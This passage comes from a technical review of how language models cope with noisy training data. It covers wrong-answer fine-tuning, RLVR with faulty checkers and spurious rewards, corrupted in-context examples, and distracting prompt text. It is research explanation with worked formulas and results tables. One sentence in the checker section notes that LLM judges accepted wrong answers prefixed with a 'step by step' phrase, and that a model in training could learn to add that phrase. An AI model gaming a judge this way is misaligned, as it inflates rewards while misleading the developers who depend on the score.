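| MBPP | Llama 8B | 40% | 49% | 43% |
| MBPP | Qwen 1.5B | 28% | 47% | 45% |
| Countdown | Gemma 2B | – | 36% | 16% |
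| Countdown | Llama 8B | – | 38% | 21% |
| Countdown | Qwen 1.5B | – | 34% | 18% |

Training on model-written solutions with wrong answers worked better than training on human-written ones in every comparison here, and on GSM8K it worked slightly better than training on model-written solutions with correct answers. The GSM8K result is hard to interpret because the 27B model supplied wrong solutions for only 594 training problems. Those problems were presumably harder than the ones in the correct set, which the researchers sampled at random from nearly 7,000. On MATH, the advantage over human-written solutions is only 2 points, or ten problems out of 500.

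One proposed explanation is that model-written solutions are closer to what the fine-tuned model would write. At the start of training on MATH, the 2B model had a loss of 0.86 on the human-written solutions and 0.58 on the model-written ones with wrong answers. The researchers also had the 27B model paraphrase the human solutions without adding detail. Training on the paraphrases raised accuracy from 17% to 20% for the 2B model and from 30% to 37% for the 9B model. But paraphrasing lowered perplexity only from 4.00 to 3.87, a drop in loss of about 0.03 nats, so something else, such as a more regular layout, may also have helped.

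Many of the solutions with wrong answers were also mostly right. The researchers read ten of the 27B model's solutions with wrong answers and ten with correct answers. Six of those with wrong answers had only minor problems, while four of those with correct answers were fundamentally flawed. In one of these four, the model counted some combinations of courses twice and reached the correct total by luck. The final answer is therefore a noisy label for the quality of the reasoning, and a dataset in which every answer is wrong may have a much lower error rate per step.

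To see how much faulty reasoning a model can tolerate, the researchers had the 27B model write completely flawed solutions, with invented formulas and false lemmas, and mixed them with solutions that reached the correct answer. The 2B model scored 12% on MATH before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, it scored 23% with no flawed solutions, 18% with a quarter, 14% with half, 12% with three quarters and 8% when all were flawed. Its starting loss was between 0.55 and 0.59 on every mixture, so the mixtures were about equally close to the model's own writing, and correct reasoning clearly mattered. The paper's subtitle, "When Distribution Matters More Than Correctness in Reasoning Tasks", therefore holds only for solutions that are partly right.

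### Rewards from a faulty checker

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes several answers to each question instead of copying worked solutions. A program called a checker, or verifier, compares the answers with a reference answer or runs tests on them. The reward is usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

Much of this research uses a training method called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which compares each reward $R_i$ with the others in its group:

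$$\text{advantage}_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean of the group}}{\text{standard deviation of the group}}.$$

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If two of eight answers are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all eight earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

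Suppose the checker accepts a wrong answer with probability $a$ (a false positive) and rejects a correct one with probability $b$ (a false negative), regardless of what the answer says. Let $R$ be the true reward. A wrong answer then earns $a$ on average and a correct one earns $1-b$, so

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{reward}] = a + (1 - a - b)\,R.$$

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, build their corrections on this formula. The first term has no effect because training compares answers with each other. With $a = 0.1$ and $b = 0.3$, wrong answers receive an average reward of 0.1 and correct ones 0.7, so the gap shrinks from 1 to 0.6. Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, the average update would keep the same direction but be 0.6 times as large. When $a + b = 1$, right and wrong answers receive the same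 average reward. When $a + b$ is greater than 1, wrong answers receive more on average, and the average update points in the opposite direction.

In GRPO, noise also changes the standard deviation of the rewards. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) show in *Rate or Fate?* that the average advantage of correct answers over wrong ones is $(1-a-b)/\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noisy rewards. With the same $a$ and $b$, this gap is 61% of its clean value on a question the model gets right half the time, 49% on one it gets right a tenth of the time, and 38% on one it gets right nine tenths of the time. Noise therefore often slows learning more than the factor of 0.6 suggests.

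### Where learning reverses

Rad and colleagues use the formula to predict how the share of wrong answers to a question, $p$, changes during training:

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{1-a-b}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. If $1-a-b$ is positive, $p$ shrinks towards zero however noisy the checker is. If it is negative, $p$ grows towards one. They therefore argue that noise below the threshold changes the rate of learning but not its final result. The equation also implies that a model can't improve on a question it never answers correctly, because it has no correct answers to reinforce.

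To test the prediction, they trained Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems and flipped the checker's verdicts at random. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of the validation problems on its first attempt. The table shows averages over five runs.

| False positives ($a$) | False negatives ($b$) | $1-a-b$ | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
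| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.16% |

The threshold falls where the formula predicts, and a checker that was only slightly misleading destroyed almost all of the model's ability. The length limit may have caused some of that collapse, since answers that exceeded it also scored zero. The claim about the final result remains untested because training stopped after 1,410 steps, when the noisy runs were still behind the clean one.

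False positives did more harm than false negatives at the same value of $1-a-b$. Rad and colleagues say this supports their result that errors disappear faster late in training if there are no false negatives, but by that result the run with 70% false positives should have done better, not worse. Their formula does explain the difference early in training. At 13% accuracy, the advantage gap is about 1.55 with 70% false negatives and 0.68 with 70% false positives. The gap becomes larger with false positives only once the model gets more than half of its answers right, which never happened in these runs.

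### A wrong answer key

A wrong reference answer breaks the assumption that the checker's mistakes don't depend on the answer. Suppose the question is $12 \times 12$ and the reference answer is 142. The checker rejects every correct answer, so $b = 1$ for this question. It accepts 142, so $a$ is the share of the model's wrong answers that equal 142. The factor $1-a-b$ becomes $-a$, which is never positive. Training on this question therefore pushes the model towards 142, or does nothing if the model never gives that answer.

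GRPO can push a model strongly toward a wrong answer key. If the key is 142, the correct answer is 144, and one of sixteen sampled answers is 142, that answer gets an advantage of 3.87, while the other fifteen, including any 144s, get −0.26. If none of the sixteen is 142, all the rewards are zero and the question has no effect, much as if it were missing from the data. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls a wrong key active if the model sometimes produces it and inactive if it never does.

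Correct keys elsewhere in the data can still protect the model, since a method that works for other multiplication problems also gives 144 here. When Yang and colleagues trained a model with half of the keys wrong, its accuracy on the mislabelled questions at first rose about as fast as on the others, then fell behind. Correct keys should protect the model less if many of the wrong keys contain the same mistake, as with the coherent false rules in Krestnikov's algebra.

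Real checkers' mistakes also follow patterns. Cai and colleagues cite research in which language models acting as judges accepted 35% to 66.8% of wrong answers that opened with a phrase about solving the problem step by step. A model in training could learn to add the phrase. Rule-based checkers tend instead to reject correct answers, such as 12/36 when the answer key lists 1/3.

### Gains from random and wrong rewards

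Some models seem to improve even when the rewards contain no information. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with RLVR and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Its accuracy rose by 29.1 points with correct reference answers, 24.1 points with reference answers that were supposedly all wrong, 21.4 points with random rewards, and 13.8 points with rewards just for presenting the answer in the right format.

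A random reward accepts right and wrong answers equally often, so $a + b = 1$ and the average advantage gap is zero. Shao and colleagues obtained gains from random rewards with Qwen models but not with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct or OLMo2-7B, which should also have improved if such rewards could teach mathematics.

A later version of *Spurious Rewards* attributes the gains from random rewards to clipping, a part of GRPO that limits how far training on one batch of answers can change a token's probability. If the limit is 20%, a token that starts at 10% reaches the limit at 12%. Above that, a positive advantage no longer raises the probability, but a negative one still lowers it. With random rewards the two would cancel if there were no clipping, so the net effect of clipping is to lower the probability. A token that starts at 90% avoids this effect because its upper limit would be 108%, which it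 can't reach. Training therefore tends to strengthen whatever the model already did often. The Qwen2.5-Math models often write out their reasoning as program code, which on this account works well on the test.

Other researchers dispute this account. According to *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), clipped training under random rewards mainly changes the entropy of the model's predictions, or how spread out they are. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the effect to data contamination. If the test problems appeared in the pre-training data, even an uninformative reward might help bring out the memorised answers.

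*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also attributes the gains to memorisation and tries to locate it in particular layers of the network. But it counts a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. That could also happen if the model had learned to reason better, so this evidence can't easily distinguish memorisation from better reasoning.

The run in *Rate or Fate?* with 50% false positives and 50% false negatives also used random rewards. The Qwen2.5 model in that run gained only 0.6 points on Python problems, so the large gains don't occur with every task, even within one model family. None of these explanations requires the model to learn anything from the random rewards.

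### Rechecking the wrong labels

A simpler problem with the experiment on wrong reference answers was that some of them were correct. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, checked 20 random examples from the dataset that Shao and colleagues had used and found that eight of the supposedly wrong answers were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, but the original key listed only one. In other cases, the checking program had failed to recognise the same answer in a different form.

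They then cleaned the whole dataset:

1. GPT-5 Pro listed every valid answer to each problem.
2. A program removed reference answers that matched one of them.
3. GPT-5 looked for matches that the program had missed because of formatting.
4. Zhu and Kang inspected 100 of the results by hand, added any errors they found to GPT-5's instructions, and repeated the process.

The procedure removed 16.4% of the examples and left 12,769. In the first sample of 20, 40% of the answers were correct. If 16.4% is the true rate, a sample of that size would contain eight or more correct answers only about 1% of the time. The first sample was still probably unusual, because the last sample of 100 contained no correct answers, which implies that at most about 3% of the remaining answers are correct.

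After training on the cleaned wrong answers, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than after training on correct ones. The gap was 10.0 points on AIME and 8.5 on AMC, two mathematics competitions. Zhu and Kang found that every level of noise they tested lowered scores, and that the average gap across the tests grew steadily from 1.5 points with 10% wrong answers to 9.8 with 100%.

The model trained on wrong answers did no better than one rewarded only for format, which suggests that the wrong answers added nothing beyond the benefit of learning the format. The wrong-answer model slightly outperformed the untrained one when each had a single attempt per problem, but fell up to 6.1 points behind when they had several. Its responses were also up to 24% shorter than those of the model trained on correct answers.

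Qwen2.5-Math-7B had generated these wrong answers itself, so most were active. The model earned 149% more reward when trained on them than when trained on correct answers, because it already tended to make those mistakes. Zhu and Kang describe this as a loop in which training confirms the model's existing errors.

They also replaced the reference answers with random integers from 1 to 1,000, and accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below that of the untrained model. Any answer that matches its random integer by luck gets a large advantage, so a few such matches may have driven much of the training.

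Zhu and Kang call the earlier findings of robustness invalid. Their criticism is fair for the claim about wrong labels, but their cleaned data can't refute the result with random rewards. Shao and colleagues assigned those rewards without looking at any reference answer, so mislabelled answers can't have contaminated them. Using a random integer as the reference answer also introduces a different kind of noise from assigning rewards at random.

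A further experiment used errors that people had made in BIRD, a dataset of questions paired with database queries. Zhu and Kang found mistakes in 372 of 600 sampled examples, corrected them, and trained five models, with 32 billion to 685 billion weights, on the original and corrected versions. Accuracy was 5.7 to 12.1 points higher with the corrected data. With only 600 examples, the models had few correct ones to learn from, so the loss might be smaller in a larger dataset. But these models were much larger than the others in the dispute, and the errors still lowered their accuracy.

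### Correcting the rewards

If the error rates are known, a developer can adjust the rewards. The first method that Cai and colleagues propose, called backward correction, solves the formula for the true reward:

$$\hat{R} = \frac{\text{observed reward} - a}{1 - a - b}.$$

With $a = 0.1$ and $b = 0.3$, an observed 1 becomes 1.5 and an observed 0 becomes about −0.17. Correct answers then average 1 and wrong ones average 0. But if $a + b$ is close to 1, the small denominator greatly magnifies random variation.

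Their other method, forward correction, needs only $b$. It multiplies the update for an accepted answer by $b$ and for a rejected one by $b - 1$, here 0.3 and −0.7. The multiplier averages $0.7 \times 0.3 - 0.3 \times 0.7 = 0$ for correct answers and $0.1 \times 0.3 - 0.9 \times 0.7 = -0.6$ for wrong ones, so training makes wrong answers less likely. A small language model rechecks some of the answers that the rule-based checker rejected to estimate $b$.

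The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks when the noise came from a real rule-based checker.

| Model | Before training | Rule-based checker | Forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3% | 31.6% | 33.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2% | 41.1% | 43.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2% | 50.8% | 53.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12.6% | 15.9% | 17.3% |

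The gains over uncorrected training are modest, between 1.4 and 2.4 points. Using the small language model as the only judge did worse than using the rule-based checker for every model.

Correction produced a much larger gain with artificial noise that depended on the format of the answer. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 17.6% without correction, less than before training, and 31.9% with forward correction. Yet the checker accepted 20% of wrong answers and at least 55% of correct ones, so uncorrected training should still have helped. Some of the difference may come from the corrections bypassing GRPO's normalisation. When errors don't depend on the answer, the average update for a question already points in the right direction, and a correction can only change its size and variability.

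Zhu and Kang tested forward correction on their own data, along with four other improved versions of GRPO: Dr. GRPO, TIS, DAPO and SAPO. These variously remove biases from the updates, discard groups in which every answer earns the same reward, or change the clipping limits. With half of the reference answers wrong, none beat ordinary GRPO by more than 2 points on all the benchmarks, and all were 3.1 to 7.3 points worse than GRPO trained on correct answers. Forward correction failed even though Zhu and Kang gave it the true noise rate. This is understandable because the method requires $a + b$ to be below 1, but a wrong reference answer makes $b$ equal to 1 for its question, and the dataset's average noise rate doesn't show which questions have wrong answers.

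### Correcting the answer key

Yang and colleagues try to correct wrong answer keys during training with a method called Online Label Refinement, which tracks the model's most frequent answer to each question. After a few passes through the data, the method replaces the key with that answer if the answer has been growing more common and has also been the most frequent over the course of training.

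Qwen3-4B-Base was trained on 800 mathematics problems with 10% to 90% of the answer keys wrong. The wrong keys were either inactive (strings the model was unlikely to write) or active (wrong answers taken from its current output). The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, on which the model scored 24.8% before this training.

| Wrong keys | Inactive, GRPO | Inactive, refined | Active, GRPO | Active, refined |
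|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5% | 44.9% | 38.2% | 44.0% |
| 30% | 38.7% | 44.4% | 37.0% | 38.7% |
| 50% | 36.1% | 44.9% | 35.5% | 41.9% |
| 70% | 36.8% | 38.9% | 35.0% | 37.2% |
| 90% | 36.2% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 25.1% |

The average gain was 3.6 points with inactive keys and 3.9 with active ones. The gains rose and fell irregularly with the noise level, which suggests that some of them reflect variation between runs. With 4,000 problems and half of the keys wrong, refinement added 5.6 points for inactive keys and 3.6 for active ones.

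The columns for ordinary GRPO also show that the two kinds of wrong key have different effects. The model improved by more than 11 points with 90% inactive keys, even though only 80 usable problems remained, but became worse than before training with 90% active keys.

Older remedies for label noise worked poorly in RLVR. Small-loss selection, which keeps the examples with the lowest loss on the assumption that their labels are correct, lowered accuracy by 17.4 points with 50% active keys. A low loss often indicates a correct label in image classification, but in RLVR it often means that the answers were all correct or all incorrect, so the model can learn little from the example.

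Refinement depends on the correct answer becoming the model's most common one. Yang and colleagues' theoretical argument assumes that the model initially gives the correct answer a higher probability than the wrong key. With 50% active keys, more than 90% of the replacement keys were correct. But the assumption is doubtful for the dataset in the dispute over spurious rewards, where the wrong keys are mistakes the model already tended to make. If the model's most common answer is one of those mistakes, refinement would leave the wrong key in place. It could also replace a correct key with a mistake the model makes consistently.

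## Corrupted examples in the prompt

A model can't memorise the wrong examples in a prompt over many passes, as it might in training, but it often has only a few dozen correct examples to outweigh them. How much the wrong examples affect its answers depends on how it has learned to combine examples. Researchers study this by training small models from scratch on prompts of labelled examples, where the model must infer a new rule in each prompt.

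### A transformer that averages its examples

In *Symmetry Reveals Layerwise Dynamics*, Lutz, Haris and colleagues (2026) trained transformers to sort points into three classes. Each point was a list of seven random numbers, and each prompt contained 64 labelled points and a new one to classify. Each class had a hidden direction, and a point belonged to the class whose direction it matched best. The directions changed from prompt to prompt, so the models couldn't store them in their weights.

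Ordinary training gave these models weights that were hard to interpret. The researchers therefore trained another version in which they randomly shuffled the seven coordinates and the three classes inside every layer, then restored the order afterwards. This forced each layer to treat all coordinates alike and all classes alike. The resulting weights were so regular that four numbers per layer could replace them, and the researchers could read off what each layer computed:

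$$A = \text{softmax}\left(\alpha XX^{\top} + \gamma YY^{\top}\right), \qquad X \leftarrow X + \alpha' A X, \qquad Y \leftarrow Y + \gamma' A Y.$$

Here $X$ holds the points' features, $Y$ holds their labels (measured relative to the average over classes), and the Greek letters are the four learned numbers. Each layer does the following:

1. It gives every pair of labelled points a weight, which is larger if their features are similar and their labels agree.
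2. It adds a multiple of the weighted average of the labelled points to each point's features, and does the same with the labels.
3. It updates the new point in the same way. This point starts without a label, so at first only its features determine which examples influence it.

Over several layers, points with the same label move closer together, and the new point moves towards one of the groups. This procedure's outputs agreed well with the ordinary transformer's, with an $R^2$ of about 0.9, where 1 is perfect agreement.

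Lutz and colleagues then retrained the models on prompts in which each label had a 30% chance of being replaced by a random wrong class, and recovered the same procedure. They suggest that averaging makes the procedure robust, because wrong labels are spread over several classes and mostly cancel out.

A short calculation supports this. Let $m_A$, $m_B$ and $m_C$ be the average features of three equally common classes. The points as a whole are centred on zero, so these averages add up to zero. Of the points labelled A, 70% really belong to A and 15% to each of the others, so their average is

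$$0.7\,m_A + 0.15\,(m_B + m_C) = 0.55\,m_A.$$

The noise makes the average shorter but doesn't change its direction, so a new point still matches the same class best.

Lutz and colleagues tested only random flips, but coherent errors would change the direction of each label's average. Suppose that 30% of the As are labelled B, 30% of the Bs are labelled C and 30% of the Cs are labelled A. The average for label B becomes $0.7\,m_B + 0.3\,m_A$. If the three classes are evenly spaced in a plane, every average turns by about 25 degrees. Each class covers 120 degrees, so a classifier that compares new points with these averages would get about 21% of them wrong, however many examples the prompt contained.

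They also prove that the procedure finds the right class under certain conditions, but the proof doesn't cover noise. It assumes that the new point is more similar to every example with the correct label than to any example with a different label, and a few flipped labels will usually violate this. Their explanation of the robustness is therefore plausible but informal.

### Fitting wrong labels and still answering correctly

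Chandrupatla, Bangayan and Leng (2026), in *Investigation into In-Context Learning Capabilities of Transformers*, mostly used a much simpler model than a transformer. It has one learned table of numbers, $W$, and computes

$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i x_i, \qquad \text{score} = \hat{\mu}^{\top} W x.$$

The labels $y_i$ are 1 or −1, and the sign of the score gives the predicted class of a point $x$. The two classes are clouds of points in $d$ dimensions, centred at distance $R$ on opposite sides of zero, with a variance of 1 in every dimension. By design, this model always averages its examples.

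The simple design makes it easier to see how benign overfitting, which usually refers to training data, can occur inside a prompt. Suppose $W$ leaves its input unchanged. If we ask the classifier about an example from the prompt, that example is already part of the average $\hat{\mu}$. It adds about $(d + R^2)/N$ in favour of its own label, right or wrong. If a share $e$ of the labels is wrong, the other examples push against a wrong label by about $(1-2e)R^2$. The classifier therefore reproduces its wrong labels roughly when

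$$d > N(1-2e)R^2.$$

A new query isn't part of the average. The examples push it towards its correct class by about $(1-2e)R^2$, with random variation of roughly $\sqrt{d/N}$. If the push is several times larger than the variation, the classifier labels the query correctly. Both conditions can hold at once because an example's influence on its own classification grows with the number of dimensions, while its influence on any other point stays small.

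In one run, Chandrupatla and colleagues used 20 examples in 1,500 dimensions, with $R \approx 9$ and 20% of the labels wrong. The first condition held because 1,500 exceeds about 970, and the second held because the push of 48 exceeds the variation of about 9. The trained classifier reproduced 99% of the labels in the prompt. It also matched 80% of the labels on new queries, the highest possible score because 20% of those labels were wrong too. With $R \approx 1.35$, the push was only about 1, and accuracy on new queries stayed around 50%, which is chance.

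If $R$ were much larger, the first condition would fail and the classifier's predictions would contradict the wrong labels in the prompt. According to Chandrupatla and colleagues, theoretical work by Frei and Vardi (2024) similarly finds that benign overfitting occurs when the classes are moderately separated.

They report an even stronger result when only the labels in the prompt are noisy. With 20% of these labels wrong, accuracy reached 100% on both the prompt's examples and new queries in 500 dimensions. With 40% wrong, they again describe the model as memorising the wrong labels and generalising well.

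The claim about 40% noise is doubtful. If each of 20 labels has a 40% chance of being wrong, at least half of them will be wrong in about a quarter of prompts. When exactly half are wrong, even an ideal learner has to guess, and when more than half are wrong, the labels point to the opposite answer. No method could therefore get more than about 81% of queries right at this noise level. Chandrupatla and colleagues also report that accuracy on the training prompts suffered most and never reached 100%, which would make sense if the validation prompts were in fact clean.

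### Ten noisy examples out of 39

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) reached a less favourable conclusion in *Understanding the Generalization of In-Context Learning in Transformers*, a study of curve fitting. They trained transformers with 9.5 million weights on waves such as $\phi \sin(x)$ and $\phi \cos(2x)$. Each prompt gave a wave's value at 39 points, and the model had to predict its value at another. The multiplier $\phi$ changed with every prompt. They also trained some models on one combination of two waves, either a sum or a product.

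The researchers then added random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to either ten or all of the 39 values. Most multipliers were between −1 and 1, so the noise was about as large as the waves. The table shows the mean squared error on single waves. Random guessing gives an error of about 0.04.

| Experiment | Trained on | Clean prompt | 10 noisy values | 39 noisy values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
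| Sums | Single waves | 0.0001 | 0.032 | 0.042 |
| Sums | Single waves and one sum | 0.0001 | 0.007 | 0.009 |
| Products | Single waves | 0.00004 | 0.023 | 0.029 |
| Products | Single waves and one product | 0.00004 | 0.016 | 0.022 |

Ten noisy values did 73% to 80% as much damage as 39 noisy values. If a model estimated $\phi$ by least squares, which averages out the errors across examples, ten would do only about 26% as much damage. These transformers therefore weren't simply averaging.

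Zhang and colleagues seem to have added noise only at test time, so their models probably had no reason to learn to average over examples. On clean data, a model that has identified the type of wave can usually work out $\phi$ from a single point, so it can safely rely on any one example. Lutz and colleagues used a classification task that requires many examples even without noise, because no single point can determine a class's direction. They also retrained their models on noisy prompts.

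Another result suggests that unfamiliar prompts were the main problem. In the experiment with sums, the error of the model trained on single waves rose from 0.00005 to between 0.16 and 0.21 when the researchers added examples with correct values at points outside the training range. This increase was several times larger than the one caused by ten wrong values. Training on a single sum also cut the damage from noise by more than three quarters, even though the test was on single waves.

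The scores also differ. Noise changes a classifier's answer only if it pushes a point across a boundary, whereas squared error changes with every small shift in the prediction. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers could train the same curve-fitting model on noisy prompts and check whether ten noisy values then do about a quarter as much damage as 39.

### Mamba and transformers with outliers

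Outliers are examples that have nothing to do with the rule. *Can Mamba Learn How to Learn?* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2024) used them to compare transformers with Mamba, a state-space model, at roughly equal numbers of parameters. Each input was a list of 20 numbers, and the correct answer was a weighted sum of them, with new weights for every prompt. The researchers replaced many of the examples with outliers and trained each model on such prompts for 500,000 steps, without requiring it to predict the outliers.

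| | Fixed outliers | Varying outliers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of examples replaced | 90% | 50% |
| Examples in the prompt | 512 | 101 |
| Input of an outlier | Always twenty ones | A random mixture of two directions unrelated to the correct weights |
| Answer of an outlier | Always 1 | Another random mixture of those directions |
| Better architecture | Mamba | Transformer |

Park and colleagues tested both architectures at the 50th clean example. With fixed outliers, nine outliers came before each clean example, and with varying outliers only one did. The weaker architecture still made progress on each task but didn't catch up with the other.

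Mamba's design suggests why it copes well with fixed outliers. A state-space model updates its memory $h$ with each token $x_t$:

$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t.$$

In S4, an older state-space model, $A$ and $B$ are the same for every token, so the memory would receive nine copies of the outlier for each clean example. In Mamba they depend on the token, so when the token is a row of ones, the model can set $B_t$ close to 0 to keep the outlier out of the memory and $A_t$ close to 1 to preserve what is already there.

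This only works if the model can recognise an outlier when it arrives. A row of ones is easy to recognise. In the task with varying outliers, an outlier's input is harder to tell from a real one, but the answers differ. A real answer is one number followed by 19 zeros, while an outlier's answer usually has no zeros. Mamba may already have stored the input by the time it reads the answer, whereas a transformer keeps every token and can still discount the input later.

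The experiment doesn't show that this difference caused the result, because the two tasks also differ in the share of outliers and the length of the prompt. A clearer test would use fixed and varying outliers at the same rate in prompts of the same length. The results also reveal little about flipped labels. A normal input with a plausible but wrong label looks like any other example, so a model has to compare it with the rest of the prompt to filter it out.

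Without outliers, too, neither architecture was better on every task. Transformers did no better than guessing when they had to work out from a prompt which two bits determined a parity, while Mamba learned to do this. Bhattamishra and colleagues had found transformers good at sparse parity, but their models learned one fixed set of bits during training. Park and colleagues also built MambaFormer, a hybrid of the two architectures, which did about as well as the better one on both outlier tasks. All of these models were small and processed only numbers, so the ranking may not hold for language.

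### Why larger models might respond more to noise

Pre-training usually enables a language model to recognize a glowing film review as positive, even if the prompt labels it negative. Wei and colleagues found in 2023 that wrong labels in the prompt could make larger models do worse than smaller ones. They suggested that larger models fit the prompt too closely and forget what they learned in pre-training, while smaller models tend to keep relying on that knowledge.

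Shi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?*, propose a mathematical explanation. They start with a single simplified attention layer that learns linear rules from a prompt. Its inputs have several features, some of which vary much more than others. The paper measures the model's size by its rank $r$, the number of independent features the layer can use.

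They prove that the best model of rank $r$ uses the $r$ features that vary most and ignores the rest. A larger model uses the same features and adds weaker ones. Let $s$ be the part of the correct answer's variance that comes from features the model uses, and $m$ the part from features it misses. If the prompts in pre-training were long, the expected squared error on a new prompt with $M$ examples and label noise of variance $\sigma^2$ is approximately

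$$m + \frac{(r+1)s + r m + r\sigma^2}{M}.$$

The first term is the error from missing features, which shrinks as the model grows. The rest comes from having only $M$ examples. Its noise part, $r\sigma^2/M$, grows with the model and has the same formula as the variance of a least-squares fit with $r$ parameters and $M$ measurements.

For example, suppose a prompt has 16 examples and the correct answer has a total variance of 1, with 40% coming from the four strongest features and 60% from the next eight.

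| Model | Error with clean labels | Error with noise of variance 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Small ($r = 4$) | 0.88 | 1.13 |
| Large ($r = 12$) | 0.81 | 1.56 |

The large model is slightly better on clean labels because it uses all the relevant features, but it is much worse on noisy ones. If all the relevant features were among the top four, the small model would be better in both cases.

In their other setting, the label is the parity of two hidden features, and size means the number of attention heads, each of which computes its own attention pattern. The best model with few heads handles only the most important features, while the best model with more heads handles all of them. If there are eight features and two are important, the larger model needs eight heads and the smaller one four, and the smaller one picks up half as much noise from irrelevant features. This result concerns irrelevant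 variation in the inputs, not flipped labels.

Both proofs assume clean labels in pre-training. A large model trained on short, noisy prompts could learn to give its weaker features less weight. Its extra flexibility would then do less harm, much as a penalty on high-order terms kept Wilson's polynomial from fitting every fluctuation in the data. As in the curve-fitting experiments, the vulnerability may result from training without noise.

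### Flipped labels in prompts for Llama models

Shi and colleagues also tested pre-trained Llama models with 3 to 70 billion weights, with and without chat training. They used five language tasks, each with two possible answers, such as deciding whether a film review is positive. Each prompt contained 16 labelled examples, and the researchers varied the share of flipped labels from none to all. They compared the models' answers with the original, unflipped labels, using 1,000 prompts per task and repeating the test five times.

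Larger models were more accurate with correct examples, but they lost more accuracy as the share of flipped labels grew. The smaller models' accuracy stayed fairly flat and seldom fell below chance. Shi and colleagues conclude that smaller models are more robust to noise.

The researchers also looked for the mechanism their theory predicts. They added an irrelevant sentence to film reviews and measured attention in the last layer of two Llama 2 models. The 13-billion-parameter model attended mainly to the review, while the 70-billion-parameter model attended to both the review and the added sentence. This is weak support for the theory, because the experiment compares only two models, and attending to a sentence doesn't mean that it changed the answer. The experiment also tested irrelevant text, which is a different fault from a wrong label. Both models date from 2023, and newer ones may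 respond differently.

### Adaptable or easily misled

Scoring answers against the original labels makes sense if the flipped labels are mistakes, but if every glowing review in the prompt is labeled "negative", the user may have intended it. For example, someone sorting reviews by whether they support a complaint might mark angry ones "positive" and glowing ones "negative". A model that learned this rule perfectly would score 0% on the test, while one that ignored the examples would look perfectly robust.

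The odds calculation for the twenty sentences in the invented language can distinguish the two cases. Suppose the labels either have their usual meaning or are swapped, and the user gets 10% of them wrong by accident either way. Each label then favours one meaning over the other by 9 to 1. If $k$ of 16 labels are flipped, the odds in favour of the swapped meaning are multiplied by $9^{2k-16}$.

| Flipped labels out of 16 | What the labels favour |
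|---|---|
| 4 | Usual meaning, by 43 million to 1 |
| 8 | Neither |
| 10 | Swapped meaning, by about 6,600 to 1 |
| 12 | Swapped meaning, by 43 million to 1 |
| 16 | Swapped meaning, by about 2 quadrillion to 1 |

A learner that starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 in favor of the labels' usual meaning should switch to the reversed meaning when ten labels are flipped, and one that starts at a million to 1 should switch at twelve. Both should ignore four flipped labels. A model that is robust and adaptable should therefore keep its accuracy until somewhat more than half of the labels are flipped, and then fall steeply towards 0%.

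On this view, losing accuracy when a quarter of the labels are flipped is a sign of fragility, while losing it when all of them are flipped is a sign of adaptability. Saying only that larger models are more sensitive to flipped labels conflates the two. It also overrates smaller models. A learner that reasoned this way would need starting odds of more than a quadrillion to 1 in favor of the usual meaning to keep it after seeing 16 flipped labels out of 16. More likely, the smaller Llama models made little use of the pairing between texts and labels. This explanation fits studies from 2022 and 2023, cited by Shi and colleagues, in which wrong labels had little effect on smaller models.

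A strong bias therefore can't protect a model from wrong labels in a prompt without also making it slower to learn an unusual rule from correct ones. A model with a weaker bias can still be robust, since even the 1,000-to-1 learner tolerates up to nine flipped labels out of 16. The learner must allow for some accidental errors, though, because otherwise a single exception would make it reject a rule.

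Asking a model to write down a rule can cause this problem, since a short program usually has no exceptions. This may be why step-by-step reasoning made DeepSeek-V3 less vulnerable to a wrong example in the cipher experiment from *Patterns Over Principles*. A model that reasons in steps can check a candidate rule against each example and set aside the one that doesn't fit. This is correct only if the example is a mistake, and the model can't rule out from ten examples that the user meant it as an exception.

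## Distracting and conflicting text in prompts to deployed models

Deployed language models often receive much more text than the user's question. A search tool may add web pages, earlier turns of a conversation stay in the prompt, and an agent (a model that acts through software tools) reads whatever its tools return. The model has to work out which parts of this text are relevant and which are true. This is a different problem from corrupted task examples, where the model has to infer a rule from the text.

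### Irrelevant text

*Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo et al., 2026) introduces NoisyBench, a benchmark built from eleven existing tests. Three test question answering from retrieved documents, and three test difficult reasoning, such as competition mathematics. Another three check for undesirable answers, such as socially biased ones, and in the last two the model serves retail and airline customers using software tools. Each of the 2,766 questions comes in four versions: clean, with random documents, with random chat history, and with a "hard negative", a text that resembles the question but doesn't help to answer it. The researchers discarded distractors that changed the correct answer or gave it away.

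The table shows average scores for the seven models they tested, all from 2025.

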